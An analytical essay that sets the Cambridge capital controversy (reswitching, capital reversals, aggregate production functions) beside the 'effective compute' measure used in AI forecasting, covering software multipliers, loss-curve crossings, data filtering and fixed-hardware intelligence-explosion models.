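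Swan tried to make the function rigorous by imagining an economy whose capital consists of Meccano, a construction toy, which owners can rebuild instantly and at no cost into whatever machine suits the current wage and interest rate. The price of a Meccano set in terms of consumption goods never changes. Capital then has a physical unit, and Robinson's objection to moving along the curve also disappears, since owners are never stuck with machines suited to earlier wages and interest rates. Swan openly called this device a scarecrow to keep off "the index number birds and Joan Robinson herself". Harcourt replies that it removes the problem instead of solving it. Real machines take time and money to replace, and their prices change.

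Samuelson made a more ambitious attempt in 1962 with his "surrogate production function". He wanted to show that an economy with many different machines could behave exactly as if it had one kind of capital. The argument depends on the wage curve, which gives the highest wage a technique can pay at each interest rate. In a stationary economy, output per worker *q* goes either to wages *w* or to interest on capital per worker *k*, so

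$$q = w + r k \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad k = \frac{q - w}{r}$$

If the wage curve is a straight line, *k* is its steepness and has the same value at every interest rate, so there are no price Wicksell effects. Two straight lines can cross only once, so reswitching is impossible. As the interest rate rises, firms move from steeper lines to flatter ones and so use less capital per worker, as the second parable requires.

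Samuelson had to assume, to get straight lines, that the machine and consumer-goods industries use labour and machines in the same proportion. A higher interest rate then raises costs in both industries by the same percentage, so the price of a machine in terms of consumer goods does not change, and the two can be added up as if they were the same good. Samuelson later realised that although he had described many kinds of capital, the model was mathematically equivalent to one with a single kind.

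Han and Schefold (2005), in *An Empirical Investigation of Paradoxes*, explain that if firms can choose between two complete techniques with straight wage curves, they can usually also combine one industry's method from the first with another industry's method from the second, and the wage curve of this mixture will not be straight. To keep every wage curve straight, Samuelson's construction therefore has to exclude the ordinary case in which a single industry changes its method while the others keep theirs.

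David Levhari, then an MIT student, tried in 1965 to prove that reswitching could not occur in a broad class of many-good economies. Pasinetti and others published counterexamples in a symposium the following year. Samuelson closed the symposium by conceding that the parables "cannot be universally valid".

### The retreat to general equilibrium

Christopher Bliss and Frank Hahn, who led the defence after 1966, stopped using a total for capital. General equilibrium theory has a separate market and price for every good at every date, so a lorry available next year and a blast furnace available the year after are different inputs. Each earns its own marginal product, and supply and demand determine all the prices together. Because the theory does not involve adding the lorry to the furnace, no common unit is necessary. Hahn criticised the aggregate production function as severely as Robinson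 did, saying it does not follow from proper theory.

This version of the theory is consistent with reswitching, but it no longer includes the parables. Bliss concluded in 1975 that general equilibrium theory does not support the idea that an input will be cheaper in an economy that has more of it. Hahn accepted that the theory need not explain the distribution of income by relative scarcity. The remaining claim is that each input's price equals its marginal product, which holds whether the interest rate rises or falls as capital accumulates.

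Cohen and Harcourt add that general equilibrium revived Robinson's other complaint, because theorists in the 1970s found no general reason to expect an economy that starts out of equilibrium to reach it. Hahn acknowledged that the theory could not claim to describe where economic processes end up. The defenders could explain prices consistently without a quantity of capital, but they had lost the simple predictions that made the quantity useful.

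### How often the paradoxes occur

How often reswitching occurs matters less to the English side than to its opponents. Sraffa held that a theoretical definition of capital must be exact, so a single contradiction was enough to reject it. Most of his opponents thought a theory could be kept despite rare exceptions. The economist Mark Blaug mocked the English side by comparing it to people who would give up cars and fly everywhere because a car turned out to need five tyres instead of four.

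For decades nobody had found a real case of reswitching. Eight studies covering seven countries, including the United States, Germany and Canada, reported none. Han and Schefold argue that those studies had little chance of finding it because they compared whole national techniques. A country that could produce everything with its 1980 methods or everything with its 1990 methods could also make steel with one set and cars with the other. With two methods per industry, two industries give four techniques to compare, and 33 industries give over 8 billion.

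Han and Schefold used 32 input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, for nine rich countries between 1968 and 1990. Each of the 496 possible pairs of tables gave every industry a choice of two methods. For each pair, they used linear programming to find the cheapest combination of methods at each rate of profit, which they treat as the rate of interest. Across all the pairs, they found 4,389 points at which a change in the interest rate leads one industry to change its method.

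| What happens when the interest rate rises | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Less capital per worker, and the industry that changes uses more labour | 4,229 | 96.35% |
| Less capital per worker, but that industry uses less labour | 100 | 2.28% |
| More capital per worker, though that industry uses more labour | 32 | 0.73% |
| More capital per worker, and that industry uses less labour | 28 | 0.64% |

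The last two rows are capital reversals, 60 in all, or 1.4 per cent of the switches. Only one menu, which combined German and Canadian methods of 1990, showed reswitching. Makers of rubber and plastic products would use the Canadian method up to a profit rate of about 64 per cent, the German method from 65 to 69 per cent, and the Canadian method again at 70 per cent. Reversals outnumber reswitching because the technique firms switch to in a reversal may be one they never used at lower profit rates, because a third technique was cheaper still.

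These rates of profit are far above any in the real economies, mainly because the tables leave out fixed capital such as buildings and long-lived machines. Han and Schefold regard this as the most important gap in their study. They also had to treat sums of money as physical quantities and assume that any country could use any other country's methods. Some of the reversals may be slight. In the one they show in detail, which combines British methods of 1979 and 1984, capital per unit of labour rises from 6.38 to 6.39.

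Schefold's later work suggests that the paradoxes are even rarer. In *The rarity of reswitching explained*, Schefold (2023) proves that the probability of isolated reswitching tends to zero in large economic systems, and finds that even a system with endless switches might contain no reversals. This supports the second parable for use in applied economics. But in *Best techniques leave little room for substitution*, Kersting and Schefold (2021) raise a different objection to the production function. If the best techniques leave firms few alternatives, firms will substitute little between capital and labour when wages or interest rates change.

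The rarity of reversals also does not give capital a unit of measurement. Han and Schefold stress that the value of the same equipment changes with the interest rate, and that reversals are only the most visible sign of this more general problem. They expect the value to change to some extent with every technique they studied. To derive output per worker from an aggregate wage curve, an economist needs the individual curves to be nearly straight, and the absence of reversals does not show that they are.

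### Who won

The English side won on the logic. Both of the main retrospective accounts agree on this, but they differ over how much it mattered.

Cohen and Harcourt ask what more it would have taken to persuade economists to change their view of the world, given that the parables held only in a one-good economy and every attempt to extend them had failed. But the two sides judged the result by different standards. The English economists thought they had refuted a theory of why capitalists earn profits. The Americans saw an awkward complication in models that still gave useful answers, and they saw no rival theory ready to replace those models. Robinson's side had done little empirical work on investment, and most economists ignored the growth models some of its members produced. Without decisive evidence, economists relied on ideology and loyalty to a method.

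Cohen and Harcourt also point out that this was the third such dispute. Clark, Irving Fisher and others argued about the meaning of capital around 1900, and Friedrich Hayek, Frank Knight and Nicholas Kaldor did so again in the 1930s. Solow once remarked that a question still open after eighty years is either badly posed or very deep, and he thought this one was badly posed. Cohen and Harcourt think it is very deep and expect it to come up again.

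Baqaee and Farhi say that the English side won the argument but arguably lost in practice. Aggregate production functions came back in the 1980s and are now in nearly every standard model of the whole economy. Baqaee and Farhi's explanation is that economists needed something to work with, and a function with one or two adjustable numbers required little data and almost no computing power, while Sraffa's detailed approach required a great deal of both. Now that data and computing are cheap, they see no excuse for still ignoring the detail.

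They therefore keep as many separate factors of production as the technology requires. Instead of assuming a formula for the economy, they start with each producer's technology, the links through which producers supply one another, and the goods that people finally buy. The aggregate production function is then the largest final output that the economy can get from given amounts of all its factors:

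$$Y = F(L_1, \dots, L_N;\ A_1, \dots, A_M)$$

Here the *L*s are the separate factors and the *A*s are the productivities of the individual producers. The method adds firms together while keeping factors separate. Increasing any factor by 1 per cent raises output by a percentage equal to that factor's share of income, so each factor still earns its marginal product. How easily the economy as a whole can replace one factor with another is a result of the model, and may depend on every producer and every link between them. The method assumes no distortions such as monopoly, and that people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are.

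The champagne paradox looks harmless in this framework. Treat labour done three, two and one periods before the sale as three different factors. Technique *a* uses 7 units of the middle one, and technique *b* uses 2 units of the earliest and 6 of the latest. A rise in the interest rate makes earlier labour more expensive relative to later labour, so compared with *a*'s labour, *b*'s early labour becomes more expensive and its late labour becomes cheaper. It is not surprising that one effect is stronger at some interest rates and the other at higher ones. A problem arises only when somebody adds the brandy, juice and wine into one sum of money and expects that sum to behave like a quantity of a single good, such as seed corn.

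Baqaee and Farhi checked that the result does not depend on an abrupt switch between two techniques. They let the two techniques make slightly different products that people can mix in any proportion. Strict reswitching then disappears, because the economy never returns to exactly the same combination of inputs. But as the interest rate rises, the ratio of capital to output still rises over some ranges and falls over others.

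Some economists see no special problem with measuring capital. They argue that skilled and unskilled labour are as hard to add as lorries and furnaces, and that counting hours, as Robinson was content to do, hides the problem without solving it. Cohen and Harcourt, however, see one difference between capital and labour. Competition tends to equalise the rate of return on different investments, so the theory needs a total amount of capital to which that single rate applies. No similar force equalises the wages of a surgeon and a porter.

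Some groups of factors can still form an exact total. Baqaee and Farhi describe an "island" of producers who are the only users of certain factors and who sell the rest of the economy a single product. The rest of the economy is affected only by how much of that product the island can supply, so the island's output can stand for all the factors inside it. Real capital goods rarely form such islands. Baqaee and Farhi show that in an economy with several kinds of machine, an economist needs to know the value of each kind, not just the total, to work out how the ratio of capital to output responds to a change in the interest rate.

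## How far the argument about capital applies to effective compute

Joan Robinson and her allies argued in four steps that a quantity of capital can't explain the rate of interest. Each step has a counterpart for the software level that forecasters multiply by compute.

| Step | Capital | AI software |
|---|---|---|
| The parts are physically unlike | Lorries, furnaces, unfinished goods | Architectures, data filters, training recipes |
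| A valuation combines them | Cost, or expected earnings | Training compute saved |
| The valuation depends on something the total should explain | The interest rate | The training budget, or the performance to be predicted |
| The total is not an independent cause | Of the interest rate | Of performance |

Forecasters certainly combine unlike things by assigning each a value. It is less clear whether this valuation is circular, and that depends on how they use the total.

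### Unlike parts, one valuation

Software is even harder to count than machinery. One haulage firm can own ten times as many lorries as another, but one laboratory can't have ten times as much of the Transformer design as another. A laboratory either uses the design or doesn't, and any number of training runs can use it at once. A software method is therefore more like one of the two techniques for making champagne than like the brandy or juice in the cellar.

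Software improvements also do different things. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) distinguish efficiency improvements, which let AI systems do the same tasks with less compute or data, from capability improvements, which let them do new tasks or do old ones better. They say it is unclear how a single measure of software quality should weigh the two kinds against each other.

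Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows what can go wrong when a model adds efficiency and capability together. The standard model of research implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead keeps two quantities separate: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough. This is a step towards Bliss and Hahn's solution of no longer adding up unlike things, but Tadepalli's equations still derive both quantities from one underlying technology level.

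Forecasters value an improvement by the training compute it saves. But people who build takeoff models usually want to know how much research the AI systems can do, and training compute is an awkward unit for that. Doubling the efficiency of running a model lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If training efficiency doubles instead, the developer gets a better model, and someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers the improvement is worth. Chan and colleagues assume the conversion is proportional, which they call "potentially questionable". They also note that existing estimates of the returns to AI research all use training efficiency, although efficiency in running models corresponds more directly to the size of an automated workforce.

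### The interest rate and the training budget

The measured gain from an unchanged architecture can rise when training budgets grow, just as the value of an unchanged machine can rise when the interest rate falls (a price Wicksell effect). Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer had about a 77-fold advantage over the LSTM at 2017 compute levels, and their fitted curves give at least a 365-fold advantage at 2023 levels.

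The analogy between capital and effective compute is imperfect because a machine produces nothing extra when a lower interest rate raises its value, whereas a Transformer does save more compute in a larger run. It would still be a mistake to credit that extra saving to new ideas.

The training budget also differs from the interest rate because developers choose it, and anyone with their records can count it without knowing anything about software. A researcher can therefore value software at a stated budget without circular reasoning. The reasoning becomes circular when a forecaster uses effective compute to predict performance.

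Suppose a forecaster compares the two architectures at 10^16 FLOP, finds that the Transformer saves a factor of 7 in compute, and uses that factor to predict the loss of a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Multiplying by 7 gives about 9 × 10^22 FLOP in LSTM units, which corresponds on the LSTM's curve to a loss of 1.15 above the irreducible part. The Transformer's own curve gives 0.76 at the actual budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A multiplier of 3,600 would give the right answer, but finding it requires the Transformer's loss at that budget, which is what the forecaster was trying to predict.

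Sraffa's question about capital applies well to effective compute. If the multiplier depends on the performance level, effective compute can restate a known result but can't help to forecast an unknown one. As with capital, one could reply that simultaneous equations solve the problem. That is correct, because a researcher who has both loss curves can work out the loss, the multiplier and the effective compute together, but the prediction then comes entirely from the loss curves.

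A second circular dependence can arise in models of the whole economy. In *GATE*, better software allows more automation, which makes the economy richer and able to invest in more compute. If larger compute budgets also make existing software more valuable, the software level depends on compute and compute depends on the software level. *GATE* avoids this by making software growth depend only on research spending, not on the size of training runs.

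### Software as an independent cause

The assumption that software grows by its own law matters most in models of a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Tadepalli uses a growth equation for software that depends on research effort and the existing level of software, and so do Chan and colleagues. Neither equation contains the training budget. Tadepalli says that the model does not cover bottlenecks in training compute, and Chan and colleagues set such bottlenecks aside for simplicity.

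The evidence for these models comes from years when training budgets grew rapidly. Chan and colleagues warn that some gains credited to research may have depended on that growth. If so, the estimated returns to research are too high for predicting progress when compute is fixed. Epoch AI says existing models of an intelligence explosion all leave out growth in training compute as a source of software progress.

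A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If doubling all the research done so far more than doubles the software level, the payoff to research, *r*, is above 1, and software progress speeds up once AI does the research. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. In Forethought's comparison, efficiency doubled every 7 months with growing budgets and every 13 months at a fixed budget, so growth at a fixed budget was only about 54 per cent as fast. Reducing the estimates of *r* in that proportion gives 0.65 to 1.02, which means progress would probably slow down instead of accelerating. Nobody has shown that the same proportion applies to those three subfields, and other errors make *r* look too low. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training. But Tadepalli's central estimate for the efficiency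 half of the problem is 1.07, so a downward correction of 7 per cent would bring it below 1.

The lack of a natural unit matters less here than Robinson's complaint about capital might suggest. Tadepalli acknowledges that the technology level has no natural unit. Squaring it would halve both the exponent that links technology to efficiency and the exponent that measures how much harder new ideas become to find. The test for an explosion uses the ratio of these exponents, which would stay the same.

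If the compute budget is fixed, most of the circularity disappears too. Researchers can rank methods by their performance at 10^26 FLOP, and that ranking doesn't depend on anything it is supposed to explain. A model of a world limited to 10^26 FLOP could validly use a rate of progress measured at that budget. Economists could not avoid the circularity by fixing the interest rate, because the interest rate was what they wanted to explain. For AI the difficulty is practical, because the published experiments that measure gains as a function of compute stop many orders of magnitude short of 10^26 FLOP.

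### Operations, incomes and experiments

The objection to effective compute applies to only one of its two factors, software. The other factor, training compute, has a physical unit. If the software factor turned out to be meaningless, forecasters would still have the count of operations and could list the software methods beside it. Economists who gave up valuing machines, by contrast, would have had only an inventory and no total for capital.

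The dispute over capital was also about whether owners deserve their profits, but forecasters don't use effective compute to justify anyone's income. Sraffa could reasonably demand an exact definition of capital in a theory meant to explain profits, but someone forecasting next year's models can tolerate an error of known size.

A single software level still hides how much the benefit differs between small and large compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP algorithms may have become only about 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to a decade of Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power from better chips). At the budgets of leading developers, they estimate a gain in the thousands. A small laboratory that relied on the larger figure would badly overestimate how much it had gained from a decade of published research.

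The greatest advantage of effective compute over capital is that researchers can run experiments. They can train an old and a new architecture on the same text at ten compute budgets and measure how the gain depends on scale. Nobody can rerun the British economy of 1979 at a different interest rate, so capital theorists had to argue about the effect of interest rates mostly with invented examples.

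The experiments that matter most take a lot of compute. An obsolete LSTM would need about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP of training to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Small experiments are not always a good substitute. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many software innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

### Whether software methods can reswitch

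In the champagne example, one technique was cheapest at both low and high interest rates but not in between. The equivalent for AI would be a method that gives the lowest loss in both small and large training runs but not in medium ones.

This can't happen if both loss curves are power laws with the same floor (the irreducible loss). Setting them equal and cancelling the floor gives

$$A_0\,C^{-\alpha_0} = A_1\,C^{-\alpha_1} \qquad \text{so} \qquad C^{\,\alpha_1 - \alpha_0} = \frac{A_1}{A_0}$$

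which has one solution if the exponents differ. If they are equal, the curves either never meet or are identical. On logarithmic axes, with the floor subtracted, both curves are straight lines. Samuelson's surrogate production function ruled out reswitching in the same way, by making every wage curve straight.

Different floors allow two crossings. Here is an invented illustration, with *C* in arbitrary units:

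$$L_1 = 1.7 + C^{-0.1} \qquad\qquad L_2 = 1.8 + 2\,C^{-0.2}$$

Writing *x* for *C*^(−0.1) and setting the losses equal gives a quadratic:

$$2x^2 - x + 0.1 = 0$$

Its solutions are about 0.362 and 0.138, so the curves cross at *C* ≈ 2.6 × 10^4 and *C* ≈ 3.9 × 10^8. The table's last column shows the gain from switching from method 1 to method 2, with method 1's budget held fixed.

| Compute | Loss, method 1 | Loss, method 2 | Better method | Compute multiplier of method 2 |
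|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 2.098 | 2.117 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 10^5 | 2.016 | 2.000 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10^7 | 1.900 | 1.880 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 10^8 | 1.858 | 1.850 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 10^9 | 1.826 | 1.832 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 10^10 | 1.800 | 1.820 | 1 | undefined |

The multiplier rises, then falls below 1, and finally becomes undefined because method 2 can never get below a loss of 1.8. Researchers who tested only between 10^5 and 10^8 would see a useful improvement and have no reason to expect it to reverse.

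The curves cross twice only under fairly restrictive conditions. The method with the worse floor must have the larger exponent, so that it improves quickly before levelling off. In this example, the floors must also differ by less than 0.125, or the curves never cross.

Differences in architecture probably don't produce such curves for loss. The floor belongs to the text, and Gundlach and colleagues found a value close to 1.9 for the LSTM and for both of their Transformers when they fitted each one separately. Reinforcement learning is different. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems using many training recipes, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems that each recipe's model solved:

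$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *R*₀ is the starting share, *R_C* is the share after *C* units of training compute, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Recipes differed in their ceilings as well as their speed. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so on the fitted curves no amount of extra compute would let the old version match the new one. Khatri and colleagues also found that methods that look better on small compute budgets can be worse on large ones. They don't report a pair of recipes whose ranking reverses twice as compute increases, but their formula would allow it, since two such curves with the same starting point can cross up to twice.

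Reswitching can occur even with a common floor if the loss curve isn't a pure power law. Kaplan's rule for balancing parameters and text gives such a curve. Suppose a developer who follows that rule can either correct the balance or adopt a hypothetical architecture that cuts compute by a factor of 1.5 at every size. According to the published formulas, the correction cuts compute by a factor of 2.6 if the old run took 10^16 FLOP, by less than 1.5 if it took between about 10^17 and 4 × 10^20 FLOP, and by 3.4 if it took 10^22 FLOP. So the correction is better for small and large runs, and the architecture is better in between.

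Most software improvements can go into the same training run, so a sensible developer would use both methods, whereas the champagne maker has to choose between brandy and juice. A change of ranking matters in practice mainly when two methods exclude each other, or when a laboratory has to decide which one its researchers should work on.

Reswitching also matters less for software than it did for capital, because a single crossing is enough to prevent researchers from ranking two methods by software level. If every pair of techniques switched only once, economists could still order them by the interest rates they suit, but reswitching makes that ordering impossible. Researchers could likewise order AI methods by the size of run they suit if the loss curves crossed only once. But the method with the higher software level is supposed to be better at every budget. If one method is better below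 10^20 FLOP and the other is better above it, neither can have the higher level.

### A filter that helps small runs and hurts large ones

The best-documented crossing involves web pages. Developers usually discard most of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, before they train on it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions of it, the loosest keeping 50 per cent of the text and the strictest 2 per cent. They trained models of many sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as was useful, and measured the loss on three other collections.

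The unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six with little compute and the best with the most compute. For it to come out ahead, the model had to be large enough and the training long enough. Unfiltered text overtook all five filters in models with 330 million parameters or more, but in a model with 15 million parameters it showed no sign of overtaking four of them, even after 100 billion tokens of training.

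Filtering training data saves compute but discards text. A developer with little compute can train on only part of the web anyway, so it makes sense to choose the good part. When compute is abundant, the model has already trained on the good pages many times and learns more from mediocre pages it hasn't seen. Large models even benefited when researchers added documents with their words shuffled into random order. Filtering therefore raises the loss floor, even though the architecture stays the same.

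The compute at which unfiltered text overtakes filtered text depends on how much text there is. Mohri and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on unfiltered text and on text filtered with RefinedWeb, a standard set of filters. The unfiltered text gave better results after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. By the usual rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, those runs took about 4 × 10^18, 4 × 10^19 and 6 × 10^20 FLOP, so a pool 15 times larger needed about 150 times as much compute.

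For the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, they project a crossing near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the largest training runs they cite. Filtering therefore still makes sense for developers who can draw on the whole web. The projection extrapolates from pools at least 24,000 times smaller, and the experiments covered only dense Transformers in the first stage of training. The crossings measured in the small pools are still enough to show that a filter has no fixed place on a scale of software quality. Its compute multiplier is above 1 for training runs smaller than the crossing but falls below 1 for larger ones, and the crossing moves with the supply of text.

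### Comparing budgets and following a history

Robinson objected to treating a series of separate economies as the history of a single one, and her objection also applies to loss curves. Each point on a curve is a model that researchers sized and tuned for its compute budget. The curve shows how these models differ, but not how the field got from one to the next or what it would have discovered if it had developed differently.

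Forethought's 155-fold gain is a sound comparison of 2017 and 2025 methods at a fixed budget of 10^18 FLOP. Reading it as a history of progress at that budget requires assuming that researchers would have found the same methods without training anything larger.

With less compute, researchers might well not have found the same improvements. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute would make improvements harder to discover as well as less valuable. In a small test, a new architecture that saves a factor of 7 can easily lose to an old one that people have spent years tuning, but at a larger scale its advantage is hard to miss. Forethought remarks that even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM today, because it might still be 100 times better instead of 1,000. Epoch AI points to training models on human ratings of their answers and training them to reason at length. Both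 would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, but became important with models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

On this reasoning, 155 is too high for a world that never scaled up. But it could also be too low, because researchers limited to small runs would have worked harder on methods that help small runs. We can't tell which from the comparison. Robinson wrote of economies in 1953 that "the very process of moving has an effect upon the destination", and that seems at least as true of research.

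Her point about having to use up old equipment applies less well here, because a laboratory can change its architecture in the next training run. Chan and colleagues note that such runs can take three months or more, which is short compared with the life of a blast furnace. Learning to use the new method well takes longer, and with the Transformer it took researchers years.

The same uncertainty affects forecasts. Fixed-budget comparisons suggest that progress would be slower without growth in compute, but Forethought thinks the evidence could also support the opposite conclusion. If each range of budgets has its own stock of undiscovered methods, AI researchers working at a fixed 10^32 FLOP might find many that nobody could have noticed at 10^27. Forethought applies this to *AI 2040*, a proposal to let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress.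 If larger runs make better methods easier to find, allowing them will also speed up algorithmic progress, even though a model with separate terms for compute and software makes the two look independent.

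## Whether usefulness in practice justifies the single number

Robert Solow kept using the aggregate production function after accepting that nobody could justify it formally. In a 1966 book review he called it either an illuminating parable or a convenient way of organising figures, which economists should use only until it gave bad empirical results or something better came along. People who use effective compute can make a similar argument. The number is easy to estimate, it matches the historical record, and the critics have no replacement that is as easy to use in a forecast.

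Nunes-Pereira and Graça Moura (2024), in *On the survival of a flawed theory of capital*, collect many versions of this defence. They call the shared position instrumentalism, the view that a theory only has to be useful for its purpose and that its truth doesn't matter. The economist Charles Ferguson granted in 1969 that the Cambridge criticism was valid, but said the real question was the empirical one of how easily firms can substitute one input for another. Mark Blaug argued that economists who refuse to aggregate anything are left with general equilibrium theory, which is no use for empirical research. Gregory Mankiw wrote that the good statistical fit of Solow's growth model reassured him, and that a poor fit would have shaken his faith in it.

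An instrumentalist still has to show that the tool works. This requires a test that the tool could have failed, in the kind of situation where people intend to use it.

### The defence in *GATE*

Epoch AI's *GATE* defends effective compute as useful in practice but acknowledges its faults. A single index treats making an existing ability cheaper the same as creating a new one. Distillation, for instance, cuts the cost of matching the best models but does less to extend what the best models can do. The index also ignores that some training steps must happen in sequence, so extra chips can't speed them up. *GATE* cites an estimate that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Because of such faults, AI could reach important thresholds for automation earlier or later than *GATE* predicts.

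Epoch AI still uses the concept, calling it a "sufficiently useful abstraction". It says it does not separate efficiency from new capabilities because researchers understand the relationship between them too poorly to model it. This is close to Blaug's argument, since the alternative is to have no model.

The evidence in *GATE* supports the compute factor better than the software factor. Scaling laws predict performance well from compute when the method is fixed. *GATE* also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who calculated in 1976 that the human visual cortex was 1.6 million times as powerful as the computers then used for machine vision. At the pace of Moore's law, computers would close that gap in about 40 years, and by 2016 they were very good at recognising images. But Moravec's calculation had no software factor, so its success is a reason to count operations but little evidence on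 whether to multiply them by a software factor.

*GATE*'s other evidence is that AI companies use effective compute themselves, for which it cites Anthropic's 2023 safety policy. That shows the number is convenient. A company that uses it to decide when a model is due for new safety tests can tolerate an error of a factor of two, because the result is a few unnecessary tests or a short delay. A forecast of self-improving AI over many orders of magnitude can tolerate much less error.

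### Fits that could not have failed

Economists trusted the production function largely because it fitted the data well. Anwar Shaikh, and later Jesus Felipe and John McCombie, argued that the good fit was no evidence for the function. According to Nunes-Pereira and Graça Moura, versions of the argument go back to 1957, and even Samuelson published a version in 1979.

The argument starts from bookkeeping. National accountants measure output in money, and all of that money goes to somebody as either wages or profits. If *V* is output, *w* the wage, *L* labour, *r* the rate of profit and *K* the value of capital, then by definition

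$$V = wL + rK$$

Let *a* be labour's share of output, *wL*/*V*, and let *g* stand for a growth rate. The definition then implies

$$g_V = a\,(g_w + g_L) + (1-a)\,(g_r + g_K)$$

If labour's share stays constant, adding up these growth rates over time gives

$$V = B\, w^{a}\, r^{1-a} \times L^{a} K^{1-a}$$

where *B* is a constant. This looks just like the Cobb–Douglas function, the most widely used aggregate production function, with *w*^*a* *r*^(1−*a*) in the place where economists put the level of technology. If that term grows smoothly, a regression with a time trend will fit almost perfectly, and the exponents will equal the shares of wages and profits. Economists had taken this match as evidence that labour and capital each earn their marginal product. But the match would appear in any economy with steady shares, including one full of monopolies or one whose machines can't be added up.

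Solow replied to Shaikh in 1974 that a production function works only if it fits the data on inputs and output without using data on income shares, and if its slopes then come close to actual wages and profits. Leaving the shares out of the regression doesn't solve the problem, though, because the money values of output, capital and labour are already linked by definition. Felipe and McCombie extended the criticism to other production functions, in which the shares can change over time.

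A function can fit the data well and still have impossible coefficients. In 2026 simulations of an economy with no valid total for capital, firms switched among many techniques, and a Cobb–Douglas function fitted the resulting totals almost perfectly. Yet some estimates implied that 1 per cent more capital raises output by more than 1 per cent, and that more labour lowers output. The coefficients also changed drastically from one period to the next, while the fit stayed close.

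An invented economy shows how this can happen. Every year labour grows by 1 per cent, capital by 4 per cent and wages by 3 per cent, and the rate of profit stays the same. Labour's share of output is 70 per cent, and output grows by 4 per cent a year.

| Exponent on labour | Exponent on capital | Technical progress per year | Implied growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.1% | 0.7 + 1.2 + 2.1 = 4% |
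| 0 | 1 | none | 0 + 4 = 4% |
| −1 | 1.25 | none | −1 + 5 = 4% |

All three rows fit every year of data exactly. In the last row, hiring more workers reduces output. We can't rule this out from the data, because labour and capital have always grown together at the same steady rates.

### Compute and the calendar

Effective compute rests on an empirical relationship between training operations and loss, not on an accounting identity. Researchers count a model's training operations and measure its loss separately, and no definition requires the two to be related, so a regression of one on the other could fit badly.

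If researchers calculate each model's software factor from that model's own performance, effective compute tracks performance by construction, because it is defined as the compute the baseline method would have needed to do as well. To test the number, a forecaster has to estimate the software factor from earlier models and use it to predict the performance of later ones.

The more serious problem is the one in the invented economy, because training compute and calendar time have risen together. Suppose that software has two sources of growth. Some improvements multiply compute by the same factor at every budget, and together they grow at a rate *g*. Others save more in larger runs, in proportion to *C*^γ. Effective compute *E* is then

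$$\ln E = (1+\gamma)\ln C + g\,t$$

apart from a constant. If compute has also grown at a steady rate *h*, so that ln *C* = *ht*, this becomes

$$\ln E = (h + \gamma h + g)\,t$$

A researcher who knows *h* can work out the sum γ*h* + *g*, but can't use the trend to find γ and *g* separately.

The loss curves for LSTMs and Transformers show how much can depend on the split between gains from new methods and gains from scaling up old ones. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, measured at the Transformer's compute budget *C*, grows as *C*^0.39. On the historical trend in compute, that is 1.73-fold a year without any new invention. The record would look the same if researchers had discovered new methods every year that multiplied effective compute by 1.73 at every scale. But if budgets stopped growing for ten years, continued discoveries at that rate would improve software about 240-fold,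 while an old method whose advantage grows only with compute would bring no further improvement.

Researchers could distinguish the two cases by comparing small and large models from the same year. But Ho and colleagues' data weren't sufficient to do so, and the selection bias that Whitfill described makes such comparisons less reliable.

For many forecasts, the split between software and compute doesn't matter. Someone who expects budgets to keep growing at the usual pace can predict how good next year's models will be from the sum alone. Solow's defence works well here, because the number can predict accurately even if the explanation behind it is wrong, as long as compute stays on its trend.

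### Forecasts with fixed hardware

Models of a software-driven intelligence explosion deliberately hold the stock of chips fixed instead of letting compute follow its trend, so they need *g* by itself.

Forethought cites two totals from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, a 21,400-fold gain with growing compute and a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP. It says that even the smaller gain comes almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer, which it reports saved about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17. Extending these figures to 10^18 gives a saving of about 60-fold, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for all other improvements over eight years.

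The following table extrapolates each of these gains and includes the 700-fold cut in the time needed to match GPT-2, which Cunningham and colleagues reported. The last column shows how long it would be until a run of 10^24 FLOP does as well as a run of 10^26 FLOP does today.

| Past gain | Gain per year | Gain after five years | Years for 10^24 FLOP to match 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,400 in eight years, with growing compute | 3.5 | 510 | 3.7 |
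| 700 in seven years, in the time to match GPT-2 | 2.5 | 110 | 4.9 |
| 155 in eight years, at 10^18 FLOP | 1.9 | 23 | 7.3 |
| 2.6 in eight years, at 10^18 FLOP without the Transformer | 1.13 | 1.8 | 39 |

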